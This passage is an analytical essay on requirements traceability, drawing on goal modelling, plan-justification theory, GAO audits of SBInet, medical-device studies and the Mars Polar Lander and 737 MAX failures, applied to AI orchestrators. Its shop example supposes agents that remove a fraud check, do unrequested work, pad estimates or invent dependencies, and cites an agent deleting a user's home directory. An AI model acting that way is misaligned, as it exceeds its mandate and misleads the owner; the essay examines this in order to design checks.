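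The trace check also depends on the fact about the fraud check. If the code calls the fraud check "address lookup" and the orchestrator takes it for a convenience feature, nothing in Dom contradicts O3, and T3 passes again. Van Lamsweerde stresses that completeness is always relative to the identified goals and known facts, and this limit applies to any trace check.

With T3 gone, the page loads in 2.2 seconds and O1 fails. The orchestrator can look for a replacement such as T6, or ask the owner whether 2.2 seconds would be acceptable. KAOS lets people negotiate or weaken a goal, because it states what somebody wants, but not facts about the world. An orchestrator that quietly raises its estimate for T1 from 0.7 to 1.0 seconds therefore hasn't solved the problem.

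KAOS would class O1 as an Achieve goal, which requires a condition that doesn't yet hold, and O2 and O3 as Maintain goals, which require something to stay as it is. This helps with the gap that O2 left in the original table, because a Maintain goal needn't have a job of its own. In rich traceability, engineers can pass a requirement down unchanged to several subsystems and mark the link with an equals sign. The orchestrator could likewise pass O2 to every subagent as a limit on its work. The subagent that was going to rewrite the product descriptions would then have been given the owner's wish.

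Adding T5, the private test copy, to T1, T2 and T3 makes the set no longer minimal, because the page loads in 1.6 seconds with or without it. The same is true of T4, the new product descriptions. KAOS also has a weaker test, under which a requirement is pertinent if some satisfaction argument uses it. T3 passes this test, but T4 and T5 both fail it, even though a careful engineer would reject T4 and keep T5.

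This is because these subgoals describe only end results. The copy is useful because it makes another subtask possible. An engineer could express this in KAOS by making the copy a milestone on the way to T2. In automated planning, researchers include such dependencies in the description of every step.

### What each step of a plan is for

Automated planning is the branch of AI that studies how programs can find a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Researchers usually describe each action, or step, by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. For example, pouring water into a cup requires an empty cup and results in a full one.

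A causal link records that one step establishes a fact that a later step, or the goal, needs. No step between the two may undo or re-establish that fact. The link therefore shows what the earlier step is for. A link from T5 to T2 would mean that T5 supplies the test copy T2 needs, which is more specific than a tick in a column.

In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (1993), which builds on their 1992 paper, Eugene Fink and Qiang Yang use links of this kind to define several grades of justification for a plan. They call a plan justified if none of its steps is unnecessary for the goal, and they define "unnecessary" in increasingly strict ways. In the table, n is the number of steps, E the total number of effects and P the total number of preconditions, and O(…) describes how the running time grows with these numbers.

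| Justification | What the plan must satisfy | Cost of computing it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | Every step brings about a fact needed by the goal or by another justified step | O(E·n²) |
| Well | No single step can be removed without breaking the plan | O(P·n⁴) |
| Perfect | No group of steps can be removed without breaking the plan | NP-hard |

Backward justification is the easiest to compute. The program goes through the plan from the last step to the first and deletes each step that has no effect supplying a fact for the goal or for a later step still in the plan. The order matters because deleting a step may leave an earlier one without a purpose, and the program will still check that earlier step.

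Some useless steps are still backward justified. Suppose somebody has a kettle of hot water and wants a cup of hot water. The plan is to pour the water into the cup and then microwave it. The microwave step is backward justified because it is the last step that makes the water hot, even though the water was hot already. Well justification rejects this step because the plan works without it.

A well-justified plan can still contain steps that can be removed together but not individually. In Fink and Yang's example, a plan fills a cup with water, empties it, fills it again and puts it in the microwave. Skipping only the emptying fails because a full cup can't be filled, and skipping only the second filling fails because the microwave needs a full cup, but the plan still works if both are skipped. Perfect justification rules out such unnecessary groups of steps.

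If the number of steps in a plan doubles and each step has as many preconditions and effects as before, the bound on computing time grows 8-fold for backward justification and 32-fold for well justification. No known method for perfect justification avoids explosive growth in the worst case. The obvious method tries every group of steps, and a plan of 40 steps has about a trillion such groups.

As a compromise, Fink and Yang offer greedy justification. Their program removes one step, then keeps removing any steps that have become impossible until all the remaining steps are possible. If the plan still reaches the goal, the removed steps weren't needed. For example, if the program removes the step that empties the cup, the second filling becomes impossible, so the program removes that too, and the water still gets hot. This takes polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some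 fixed power of the plan's size. Greedy justification is stricter than well justification, but it doesn't guarantee a perfect result.

### Running the procedure on the shop's subtasks

Applying backward justification to the checkout page first requires describing the subtasks as planning steps. Fink and Yang's definitions use facts that are either true or false, not times in seconds, so O1 has to be replaced by the three facts the arithmetic relied on: the images are small, the payment script loads late, and the fraud check doesn't run.

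| Step | What it needs | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| T5: build a private test copy | Nothing | A test copy exists |
| T1: compress the images | Nothing | The images are small |
| T2: load the payment script later | A test copy exists | The payment script loads late |
| T3: remove the fraud check | Nothing | The fraud check doesn't run |
| T4: rewrite the product descriptions | Nothing | The descriptions are new |

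The program starts at the bottom and deletes T4, because neither the goal nor any later step needs new product descriptions. It keeps T3, T2 and T1 because each brings about one of the three facts in the goal. It checks T5 last. T5's effect, a test copy, is not in the goal, but the program keeps T5 because T2 needs that copy: somebody has to try out the late-loading script before customers pay with it.

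This matches an engineer's judgement better than minimality did. It also means T5 can lose its justification. If the owner decides against changing the payment script, T2 disappears, and on the next run the program will find that nothing needs the copy. The vaguer link from T5 to O2 would remain after that decision. But the program has only established that something needs the copy, so the assessors' questions about the payment password and real charges are still unanswered.

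T3 passes at every grade. With O1 measured in seconds again, the plan of T5, T1, T2 and T3 is perfectly justified, including what T3 does to the fraud check, because no step or group of steps can be removed. Removing T5 leaves T2 without a test copy, and removing any of the others leaves the page at 2.1 seconds or more. If the goal included O3, T3 would destroy a fact that the goal requires. The plan would then be incorrect, and Fink and Yang's definitions apply only to correct plans. A program would have to check that the plan was correct before checking whether each step was needed.

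Justification can also change during the work. Fink and Yang note that STRIPS, an early planning program, kept a table for monitoring a plan during execution. Using the table amounts to justifying the remaining steps from the current situation. If T1 saves 1.0 seconds instead of the expected 0.7, the page loads in 1.9 seconds after T1 and T2, and a test for well justification at that point would remove T3. The same test could have stopped the search agent in Shen and colleagues' example once it had found the actress.

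### Steps described in prose

All of these definitions require a list of preconditions and effects for each step. Researchers in automated planning write these lists by hand for a limited world of cups and kettles. An orchestrator built on a language model usually assigns a subtask in a few sentences of instructions, such as "make the payment script load after the rest of the page". Nobody has recorded what the subtask needs or changes, so a program can't look it up. Another language model could extract the lists from the instructions, but the result would depend on how that model interprets them.

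In the shop example, the program kept T5 because of a single entry in the table. If the orchestrator had written that T2 needs nothing, the program would have deleted the test copy along with the new product descriptions. Whether a late-loading script "needs" a test copy is a matter of professional caution, since a subagent can edit the live page directly. The entry is also easy to abuse, because an agent that wanted to keep T4 could just add that T2 needs the final product descriptions, and T4 would pass the backward procedure. KAOS has the same weakness in Dom, where a convenient assumption can make almost any subtask look necessary.

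Effects missing from a step's description matter even more. Planning programs usually assume that a step changes only what its description lists, and van Lamsweerde adopts the same rule for operations in KAOS. The rule is reasonable for an operation that opens train doors, because the engineers who specify it also decide which variables it may change. But a subagent with access to a shop's files can change anything those files control. Even an honest description of the clean-up that deleted a Codex user's home directory would not have listed the deletion among its effects.

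Agents also usually don't know the size of an effect in advance. T1 might save 0.3 seconds or 1.0, depending on the images, and the subagent must compress them to find out. If it saves 0.3, the three subtasks would bring the page to exactly 2.0 seconds, which is not under 2. The refinement that looked complete at the start would then have a gap that could not be seen from the links in the table.

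## Do organisations keep the links that the standards require?

Outsiders seldom learn whether the links exist because companies rarely publish their trace records. One exception is SBInet, a programme to monitor US borders with cameras, radars and ground sensors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked a random sample of its requirements and reported in 2008 that most of the links were missing. The GAO repeated the check for a 2010 report and found nearly all the links in place.

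GAO judged SBInet by the programme office's own plan and general guidance on buying complex systems, rather than by a safety standard like those for aircraft or medical devices. Both the plan and the guidance call for the same two-way links.

### Two samples from one database

SBInet belonged to Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and Boeing was the main contractor. Its requirements had several levels. Operational requirements, at the top, described what border patrol agents needed. System requirements applied to SBInet as a whole, component requirements to items such as radars, and design requirements to particular products, such as a long-range camera. Each component requirement also needed a verification method, a stated way to check that the equipment met it.

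GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2008) randomly sampled 59 of the 1,666 component requirements in the contractor's database. It checked whether each one could be traced up to a system requirement and from there to an operational requirement, and down to a design requirement and a verification method. GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2010) did the same with 60 of the 1,008 component requirements in the database in July 2009. The table gives the estimated share of component requirements that failed each trace, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

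| Trace from a component requirement to | Failed, 2008 report | Failed, 2010 report |
|---|---|---|
| A system requirement | 48% (34–61%) | 3% (0–11%) |
| A system requirement, then an operational requirement | 76% (64–86%) | 5% (1–14%) |
| A verification method | 20% (11–33%) | 0% (0–5%) |
| A design requirement | 100% (95–100%) | No estimate |

The intervals are wide because the samples are small, but chance can't explain the difference between the two reports. The share of component requirements with no system requirement above them is about a third or more across the first report's interval, and about a tenth or less across the second's. The last cell has no estimate because the 2010 sample included too few design requirements to generalise from.

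The first two rows of the 2008 column describe different faults. About 28 of the 59 sampled component requirements (48%) had no parent at all. Another 17 or so had a parent, but nobody had recorded which operational requirement that parent served. More than half of the roughly 31 component requirements with a parent therefore could not be traced to anything a border patrol agent needed. An auditor who looked only one level up would have reported the 48% and missed the other 17 or so.

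This matters for agents that call their own subagents. Every subtask in such a system can link to the subtask directly above it without the chain ever reaching the person's objective, so a check has to follow the links all the way to an objective clause.

The last row shows 100% because, according to programme officials, the office's copy of the database contained no design requirements to link to. That figure alone doesn't show that the designers ignored the requirements. However, the programme's own design review in June 2008 found no evidence that the system requirements had shaped the design for the first two sites, and the government did not accept the design.

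### Why the links were missing

Officials could not explain most of the gaps. GAO attributed this partly to the office's weak oversight of the database, which the contractor had created in December 2006. The office began asking for a copy in autumn 2007 and received one in March 2008, so for more than a year it could not see the links it was supposed to check. According to the programme's chief engineer, the contractor had been reluctant to share the database because it considered it immature. Security problems had also kept the office from getting direct access.

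The office obtained direct access after the auditors tried to trace the sample. Even then, officials weren't sure the database contained all the system requirements, so they didn't rely on it at the June design review and tracked the requirements by hand.

The office also approved requirements before it had a plan for managing them. It approved the operational and system requirements in March 2007 and several sets of component requirements between June and October of that year, but it did not approve the plan until February 2008. GAO found the plan consistent with good practice. It requires links back to higher-level requirements and forward to test methods, and it makes a named team responsible for holding the contractor to them.

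The department accepted the recommendation to trace its requirements, but objected to the idea that the steps must come one after another. It described its own method as a spiral, in which engineers write initial requirements, build and test a draft design, and then settle the final requirements and design together. Many projects work this way, and agents do so even more, because an orchestrator often learns what the next subtask should be from the result of the last one. This method explains why some links to the design did not exist yet, but it is a weaker excuse for the missing upward links, because the system and operational requirements had been under formal control for a year when the office received its copy of the database.

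### How the office repaired them

After the first audit, the programme office and Boeing went through the requirements one by one, built a matrix with links in both directions, and used it to update the database. By July 2009, ten months after the first report, the failure rates had fallen to those shown in the right-hand column.

The number of component requirements had also fallen, from 1,666 to 1,008. An orphan can disappear from a database because somebody finds its parent or because somebody deletes it. Both are legitimate repairs, but GAO's percentages don't separate them, so the improvement doesn't show that several hundred requirements each gained a well-considered reason.

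SBInet had a centre that monitored its network and protected it from attack. Two months after the programme finished its design review in October 2008, it had dropped about 33% of the centre's component requirements and 43% of its design specifications. Officials said that some duplicated another specification, some were badly written, and some concerned the security of a system that SBInet would never connect to. Backward tracing is meant to expose unneeded requirements like those in the last group, but a reviewer would have had to read them to notice the problem, because somebody could easily have linked them to a general requirement for security.

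### What complete links did not fix

Some of the repaired links led up to bad requirements. In November 2007, an internal review by the department had found 19 operational requirements to be incomplete, unachievable, unverifiable or unaffordable. Twelve of them applied to Block 1, the first version of SBInet that the department meant to install. GAO compared the texts and found that 11 of the 12 were unchanged and that the small edit to the other did not address the criticism.

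One requirement was that the system provide complete coverage of the border. The reviewers thought that nobody could define complete coverage precisely enough to test it, and that the terrain would make it too expensive anyway. Another requirement was that the system detect and identify several simultaneous events, but it didn't specify the number of events, the area, or the equipment involved.

By September 2009, these 12 requirements were the source of 16 system requirements and, through those, of 152 component requirements, about 15% of the total. Each of the 152 could have passed a trace check, since each had a chain of links leading to the top, but the links also made it possible to count the affected requirements. An auditor who tried this with the March 2008 database would have been unable to follow about three-quarters of the chains all the way.

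Officials had left the 12 requirements unchanged because they planned to resolve the problems during testing, but vague requirements made the testing harder. Testers had to rewrite about 71% of the test cases for the system and its components while running them, partly because programme and contractor staff disagreed about what would show that a requirement had been met. The office waived some requirements because they were too vague. One said that camera equipment should not exceed the capabilities of its users, which officials decided nobody could measure.

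The shop owner's first clause has a milder form of the same fault, since it does not specify the device or connection. If T1, T2 and T3 all link to O1, this ambiguity affects all three, and the table can be complete without showing it.

The auditors also examined how the office decided that a requirement had been met, or "closed". Eight of the component requirements in the 2010 sample had child design requirements. The office had closed four of the eight without considering whether their children were closed. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, but officials confirmed that this had been standard practice. They had written the closure criteria for many parents before working out which children belonged to them, and they said the schedule left no time to reconcile the two.

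GAO relied on guidance that every child should be closed before its parent, which is stricter than logic requires. If T1 and T2 are done and the checkout page's measured load time is 1.9 seconds, the owner can reasonably mark O1 as met while T3 is still open. The open child is then either unnecessary or a sign that the measurement missed something, and somebody should find out which. The office was at fault for not looking at the children at all. It promised to change the practice but did not commit to reviewing the parents it had already closed.

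### How the programme ended

In January 2010, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a reassessment of SBInet. The department's letter to GAO cites continuing delays, doubts about the programme's long-term viability, and the lack of an adequate comparison of its costs and benefits. The department froze funding for Block 1 beyond the first two sites in Arizona and cancelled the programme in January 2011.

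By then the planned coverage of SBInet's Block 1, which was to cost about $1.3 billion, had fallen from about 655 miles of border to about 387. The department had also relaxed the performance targets so far that the system would pass even if it identified fewer than half of the items of interest that crossed. GAO attributed the decline to causes including weak requirements, the limits of commercially available equipment, and pressure to meet deployment dates.

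The department did not list missing links among its reasons for the reassessment, and the links were in good order about six months before it began. SBInet is therefore not a good example of a project that failed because of poor tracing. Repairing the links did not save the project either, and finding out whether better links generally lead to better products would take studies that compare many projects.

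### Medical devices and safety-critical software

Makers of medical devices include trace records when they ask the FDA for permission to sell a product. Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined ten of these submissions in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*. They conclude that the traceability information manufacturers give to regulators is often weak, "casting doubt rather than confidence in a product's integrity".

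Rempel, whose dissertation also draws on this study, reports that all ten manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies. Individual links and whole chains of links were missing. Other links were redundant or connected items at the wrong level of detail, which made it very hard to understand why a particular link existed.

This finding carries some weight despite the small number, because manufacturers prepared these records for a regulator, and such records are likely to be tidier than those that stay inside a company. But a poor record doesn't prove that a manufacturer skipped the work. An engineer may have thoroughly tested an infusion pump's alarm without entering the test in the table, and the FDA reviewer can't tell that alarm from an untested one. The submissions also predate the FDA's 2023 guidance, so they may not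 reflect what manufacturers send today.

In 2014, Rempel and colleagues made a broader comparison of seven safety-critical software projects with the guidelines relevant to each. None conformed fully. Several were open-source projects and not certified products, so no assessor had ever had to approve their records, and the result is weaker evidence of what happens in a company that needs a certificate.

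The method is useful in its own right, because a program could apply it to the records of an agent system. Rempel's dissertation describes an assessment in four steps:

1. Collect the project's items and links from wherever the engineers keep them.
2. Work out what types of item and link the project uses.
3. Match these to the types that the guideline, or the project's own goals, call for.
4. Look for problems in the links themselves.

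The third step is needed because projects rarely use a guideline's vocabulary. If a team calls its high-level requirements "features", a program that searches for "high-level requirement" will report them all missing. The same problem would arise with agents if one orchestrator recorded "goals" and another "milestones".

The step also depends on somebody having decided which links the project needs. Rempel thinks this decision has to come before any assessment, because a project that wants to trace the effects of changes needs different links from one that has to convince a regulator. Without it, an assessor can count the links but can't tell whether they are the ones the project needs.

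A seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, reached a similar conclusion from work on guidelines for cars, aircraft, medical devices and space systems. It called the gap between the links that guidelines prescribe and those that manufacturers deliver "significant". The main evidence in this section is more than ten years old, and much of it comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Engineers' tools have changed since then, and the figures for any one industry may now be better or worse.

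### Common defects

The audits and studies describe a fairly small set of faults. The table illustrates them with the infusion pump, whose requirement P1 is to warn the nurse within 5 seconds of the line becoming blocked. P1.1 is to read the line pressure, and P1.2 is to sound the alarm. Test A checks the pressure reading, and Test B checks the start-up melody.

| Defect | Example from the pump | Where auditors or researchers found it |
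|---|---|---|
| Missing path: a whole kind of link is absent | No requirement has a link to the risk analysis | FDA submissions; SBInet's design links in 2008 |
| Missing link: one item lacks a link that similar items have | P1.2 has no test | FDA submissions; SBInet in 2008 |
| Redundant link | Test A has a link to P1 as well as to P1.1 | FDA submissions |
| Wrong level of detail | One link joins the whole requirements document to the whole folder of tests | FDA submissions |
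| Incorrect link | The matrix gives Test B as the test for P1.2 | Tests of SBInet's network centre |

Rempel groups such problems under completeness, appropriateness and correctness. The familiar statistics mostly measure completeness. GAO's failure rates, for example, count the requirements that the auditors could not trace, so an incorrect link would probably have counted as a success. Testers of the network centre found the incorrect links in the table separately, when they discovered requirements matched to the wrong test cases.

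A redundant link can cause trouble later. Suppose the hospital replaces the pressure sensor and the team drops P1.1. The team should then drop Test A too, or at least review it, but the test's second link, to P1, makes it look as if it still has a purpose. The vague link from T5 to O2 in the shop would have the same effect.

The easiest way to satisfy a careless check is to make links at the wrong level of detail. If one link joins all the requirements to all the tests, every requirement is linked to a test and every test to a requirement. An orchestrator could do the same by linking each subtask to the owner's whole message. The links would be true in a sense, since each subtask does arise from that message, but T4 and its new product descriptions would have the same justification as T1.

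### Records made after the fact

Several of these faults share a cause. According to Rempel, engineers rarely plan their links and often add them at the end of a project, and most links are made by people whose mistakes nobody notices. The links also become less accurate each time somebody changes the software without updating the record, which doesn't show which parts are out of date.

SBInet shows that a determined team can reconstruct links later, but the office and the contractor had to examine the requirements by hand to do so. Also, someone who has to find a parent for a thousand existing requirements will probably find one for most of them, whether or not the parent was the reason for writing the requirement. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the office invented links, but GAO's figures could not have revealed any that it had.

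The Dagstuhl seminar gives two reasons why guidelines ask for traceability links. The links show directly that engineers have dealt with particular hazards, and their presence is indirect evidence that a team has followed good practice all along. A matrix written in the last month before certification can still show that engineers dealt with those hazards, if its links are correct, but it isn't evidence that the team followed good practice throughout.

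Certification can discourage engineers from keeping the record up to date. Rempel describes what practitioners call the Big Freeze, in which assessment costs so much that a product becomes difficult to change once it is certified. He therefore argues for continuous assessment and built a prototype that can check a project's links each time somebody changes an item.

An agent system would need something similar, because an orchestrator may add, change or drop subtasks within minutes. It also has an advantage over the border programme, because the orchestrator knows why it is writing a subtask and can record the link then with very little effort. If a program requests the links only after the subagents have finished, the orchestrator has to supply a parent for work that already exists, and it will probably supply one for T4.

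## Does better traceability lead to better systems?

An experiment gives good evidence that trace links help programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The evidence that links reduce defects is weaker because it comes from an observational comparison of software components. The evidence on safety consists of accident investigations and a study of errors. In most of these cases, a simple check for missing links would probably not have caught the fault.

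### Finding the right place in the code

Advocates of traceability had claimed for years that it makes software easier to understand and maintain, but nobody had published a test of this. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed had 71 participants redo real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, half of the tasks with trace links and half without.

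Antony, who works for a company that sells traceability tools, gives the fullest account of the individual figures in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*. The two programs were GanttProject, which draws up project schedules, and iTrust, a web application for medical records. Each had four tasks. The GanttProject tasks came from real bug reports, and the researchers derived the iTrust tasks by comparing older and newer versions of its specification.

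In the tasks with links, a separate window next to the code listed the links. Clicking one opened the right file and highlighted the relevant part. Participants sketched their solutions on paper because Mäder and Egyed wanted to measure problem solving rather than programming skill. A solution counted as correct if it would have fixed the bug or made the change, even if the original developers had done it differently.

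| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 s | 678 s |
| Share of correct solutions | 50% | 74% |
| Time spent per correct solution | 1,778 s | 916 s |

The published figures, 24% faster work and 50% more correct solutions for people with links, correspond to the first two rows. The 50% is a relative increase, since the share of correct solutions rose by 24 percentage points. The last row divides the first by the second, which assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and that somebody notices the failure and tries again. In a real project a wrong fix can go unnoticed for months, so the gain in correctness probably matters more than the three and a half minutes saved per task.

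All but two participants felt that the links had helped them. A few found some links confusing and asked for comments on them. Auditors also asked Romanski's company for such comments.

The participants received ready-made links, so the figures exclude the time needed to record them. If recording the links for one of these programs took 35 hours, developers saving 211 seconds per task would have to complete about 600 tasks to recover that time, or fewer if the links also helped them avoid wrong fixes. The participants were also working on other people's programs, and a developer who wrote the code last month would presumably gain less.

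The experiment measured how well people find their way around code. In *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?*, Mäder and Egyed present an earlier version with 52 participants as a study of navigation. The researchers chose the tasks, so none of the participants had to decide whether a task was worth doing.

In the shop, good links from the checkout page to its code would help a subagent find the images it has to compress. They would also help the subagent assigned to T3 find every place where the page calls the fraud check, so it would remove the check faster and more thoroughly. The experiment didn't test whether the same links help when tracing upwards from a piece of work to check that it serves the objective. It also didn't test change impact analysis, which uses links to list what a change affects. A summary of this research in the collection *Grand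 Challenges of Traceability* (2017) calls for further studies of change impact analysis.

### Fewer defects in well-linked components

If programmers with traceability links make fewer wrong changes, software with more complete links should contain fewer defects. Rempel and Mäder tested this on medium-sized and large open-source projects. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) outlines an early version of the study, and the full paper, *Preventing Defects* (2016), covers 24 projects.

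For each component of each project, they measured how far the existing links would support a particular development activity. They did this for four activities that help programmers implement requirements, and compared the results with the number of defects in the component. The comparison used a multi-level Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts. In simplified form,

expected defects = exp(a + b·c + …)

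where c is the completeness of the links, b is the effect the researchers want to estimate, and a can differ from project to project. A negative b means that each further step in completeness reduces the expected number of defects by the same percentage. Letting a differ between projects prevents a project that is simply buggier than the others from distorting the result.

For three of the four activities, components with more complete traceability links had significantly fewer defects. Rempel and Mäder call the effect strong, and Mäder concludes that traceability "significantly affects the defect rate in a component".

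That wording is stronger than the study can support, because nobody assigned which components would have good links and which would have poor ones. Careful developers may both record links and make fewer mistakes, in which case forcing careless developers to record links would achieve little. Developers who rush a component before a release might leave out links and introduce defects for the same reason. A well-understood component is also easier to link and to get right.

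Another possible bias would make the association between links and fewer defects look weaker than it is. Open-source projects usually record defects and links in the same place, so a team that neglects its links may also fail to record which component a defect belongs to. Its poorly linked components would then appear to have fewer defects than they do. The experiment adds some support for a causal reading because it shows one way links could prevent defects. Together, the two studies make it likely that links reduce defects somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

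### A company that did without the links

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a counterexample of sorts at a large telecommunications company. Researchers from Sweden's Blekinge Institute of Technology tried to find out why the company's testing effort did not seem to match the quality of its products. They planned to identify troublesome requirements, such as those that attracted many issue reports (records of defects), and then check whether the tests for those requirements were poor.

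The first half of the plan worked because each issue report named the requirement it concerned. The second half failed because the company had no links between requirements and tests. The researchers looked for an indirect link through commits, or saved code changes, since an issue report might name the commit that fixed the problem, and that commit might lead to a test. But only about 10% of the reports named a commit.

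They then searched in the other direction, through commit messages from 2016 to mid-2020. Developers had to use a template with a field for the issue being fixed, yet the search found few matches. In a random sample of 50 messages, automatic tools or developers tidying up code had filled in most of the templates. An agent system that requires a "parent" field on every subtask could easily end up with similar entries.

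The missing links thus prevented the company from learning which requirements had weak tests. Fucci and colleagues ask how a company with thousands of developers and millions of lines of code can still deliver on time to satisfied customers without those links. They suggest that its organisation and architecture make up for them, and that the need for traceability "may have been overstated" in the academic literature. They also know of no empirical evidence from industry that a project needs traceability to succeed.

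The study covers one company, and the researchers did not measure product quality or customer satisfaction. The project also began because the company's own testers suspected a quality problem. The study does show that a company can manage day to day with only a few kinds of link. The staff used links between requirements, and between requirements and issue reports, and had little use for the rest.

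### Who records the links and who uses them

Traceability links take work, and the people who do it are often not the ones who benefit. For *Benefits of Traceability in Software Development*, Arkley (2007) interviewed 19 engineers from nine projects at the defence and aerospace company BAE Systems and its joint ventures. The projects included the Eurofighter Typhoon and the fuel system of the Airbus A380. Most engineers considered tracing a burden with no direct benefit to their own work. One described it as a "quality, rubber stamping process".

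Every engineer was dissatisfied with the tracing tools, most often because of the data entry. Engineers had to copy information into the tools in a special format, which few people were trained to do. Backlogs built up, the links fell behind the actual design, and engineers stopped trusting them. Managers thought the benefits didn't justify the cost of the labour.

Some projects gave the job of recording links to a separate quality team. This freed the developers, but the number of wrong links rose and the record still lagged behind. Arkley attributes this to how engineers turn requirements into designs. They settle ambiguities in conversation, reuse designs that worked before, and follow local habits that nobody writes down. Someone who wasn't involved can't reliably tell which part of the design meets which requirement.

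This leads to what Arkley calls the Traceability Benefit Problem. Development engineers are the best people to record the links, but they don't benefit from doing so, so they give it a low priority and the record becomes incomplete, inaccurate and out of date. Arkley suspects that some of the complaints about tools were excuses, since engineers who needed the links would have found a way to improve the tools. His interviews took place in 2002 at one group of companies, but he found much the same problems in two surveys from the 1990s.

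One project in his own survey avoided the problem. Four or five engineers at BAE Systems made motion sensors for the stability systems of cars, and each car manufacturer wanted its own variant. *Tailoring Traceability Information to Business Needs* (Arkley, Riddle and Brookes, 2006) describes how the team first decided what it needed the links for. One purpose was to find out which parts of an existing sensor it could reuse.

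When a customer sent a draft specification in May 2002, the team established in less than a month that about 40% of the requirements were new, 40% were unchanged and 20% needed a minor modification. By following the links from the old requirements, it found that it could reuse 65% of its high-level tests with at most a minor change. That share stayed constant until delivery in October 2003, which suggests that the links pointed to the right tests. The links also served as proof for the customer, who would accept the software only when the team could trace every requirement to a test result.

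Arkley and colleagues report that the company's profitability rose, but they give no figure and had no similar team without links for comparison. Still, the engineers thought the benefits outweighed the effort, which is especially notable because small teams at a single site generally managed without formal tracing in Arkley's survey.

Arkley and Riddle (2005) had earlier proposed a more general remedy, in *Overcoming the Traceability Benefit Problem*, for when one team hands requirements to another and later changes them without asking. The two teams would use the traceability links to negotiate each change, so both would have a reason to keep the links accurate.

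An orchestrator and its subagents have a similar relationship. An orchestrator can record links with little effort, which largely removes the main cause of the benefit problem. The errors made by the separate quality teams are another reason for the orchestrator to record the links itself. A link could also be useful immediately. A subagent that knows it is compressing images to make the page load in under 2 seconds can stop once the page is fast enough.

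### The Mars Polar Lander

The case for tracing in safety-critical work rests mainly on avoiding failures too rare to show up in an experiment. One of the best-known software failures involving requirements probably caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999.

The lander had sensors to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut down the descent engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors could briefly signal a landing that had not happened. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engines would then have shut down as soon as the software began to use the sensor data, 40 metres above the surface. The lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

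Nobody can be sure of this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. According to the testimony reproduced in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board listed other plausible causes, including a loss of control and surface conditions the landing design could not handle. A separate assessment team considered premature shutdown the most probable direct cause, and almost certain if the lander reached the final phase of its powered descent.

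Accounts differ on what the requirements contained. The assessment team testified that there was no software requirement to clear the false signals (SpaceNews, *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*). Dr. Dobb's reports that engineers knew how the sensors behaved and required the software to ignore such signals, but the requirement did not describe them, so the software designers failed to allow for them. These accounts could both be true if the requirement existed at a higher level but did not reach the software specification. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) is consistent with this, since it records that neither the software requirements specification nor the test plans called for verifying that the software was immune to the signals.

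Whether a trace check would have caught the fault depends on which account is right. If ignoring the false signals was a separate higher-level requirement and no lower-level requirement traced to it, forward tracing would have shown it as uncovered. If it was part of a broader requirement about the touchdown sensors, it would have looked covered, because other software requirements on those sensors would have traced to that broader requirement. If the designers had a link to a requirement that did not mention the signals, the check would have passed and they would have made the same mistake. A written reason for that requirement would have helped, because they would have learned what the software had to guard against.

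If no requirement existed, there was nothing to trace. A link from the hazard of a false landing signal could have exposed the gap, but only if somebody had recorded that hazard. NASA's rules now require such links.

The team also had a chance to find the problem by testing. During a test of the whole lander system, the sensors were wired incorrectly because of a design error, so the false signals did not show up. The team didn't repeat the test with the correct wiring. A traceability matrix would have linked the touchdown sensors to a completed test.

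### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, a flight-control function that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The FAA asked a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA itself, and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the function.

The panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. Information about MCAS was spread over so many documents that it was difficult to judge whether the aircraft complied with the rules. Boeing had also changed the function during development without consistently updating the hazard assessments. One change allowed a single activation to move the tail surface by up to 2.5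 degrees instead of 0.6.

A check for orphans would not have flagged MCAS, because a reviewer could trace its purpose to a certification rule. Boeing added it so that the aircraft would handle acceptably when its nose was high. Links would have been more useful after Boeing revised the requirement to allow a larger movement. Anyone who followed them from the new requirement to the hazard assessment would have found that the assessment was based on the smaller movement. This is ordinary impact analysis, which works only if somebody follows the links after each change and acts on the result.

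The assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation and counter it, and the links would not have corrected that assumption. The panel criticised Boeing and the FAA for not adequately reviewing and validating such assumptions. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the fault was in ASM, the assumptions about the world, and the links that passed through it were valid. Engineers who had written a satisfaction argument would at least have had to state the assumption, and someone could then have looked for ways it could be false.

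### Safety-related errors on two spacecraft

Accidents are too rare to be a good sample of software faults. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory classified 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and compared those that could have endangered the spacecraft with the rest.

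The safety-related errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software would interact with the rest of the system. Both kinds of error resemble the lander's probable fault, which occurred six years later.

A trace check is poorly suited to finding errors of the first kind. If the documents leave out something the spacecraft needs, every documented requirement can still have a parent, children and a test, and the record will look complete. Links can help with the second kind by leading a software developer to the requirements on neighbouring hardware, but the developer could still misunderstand them.

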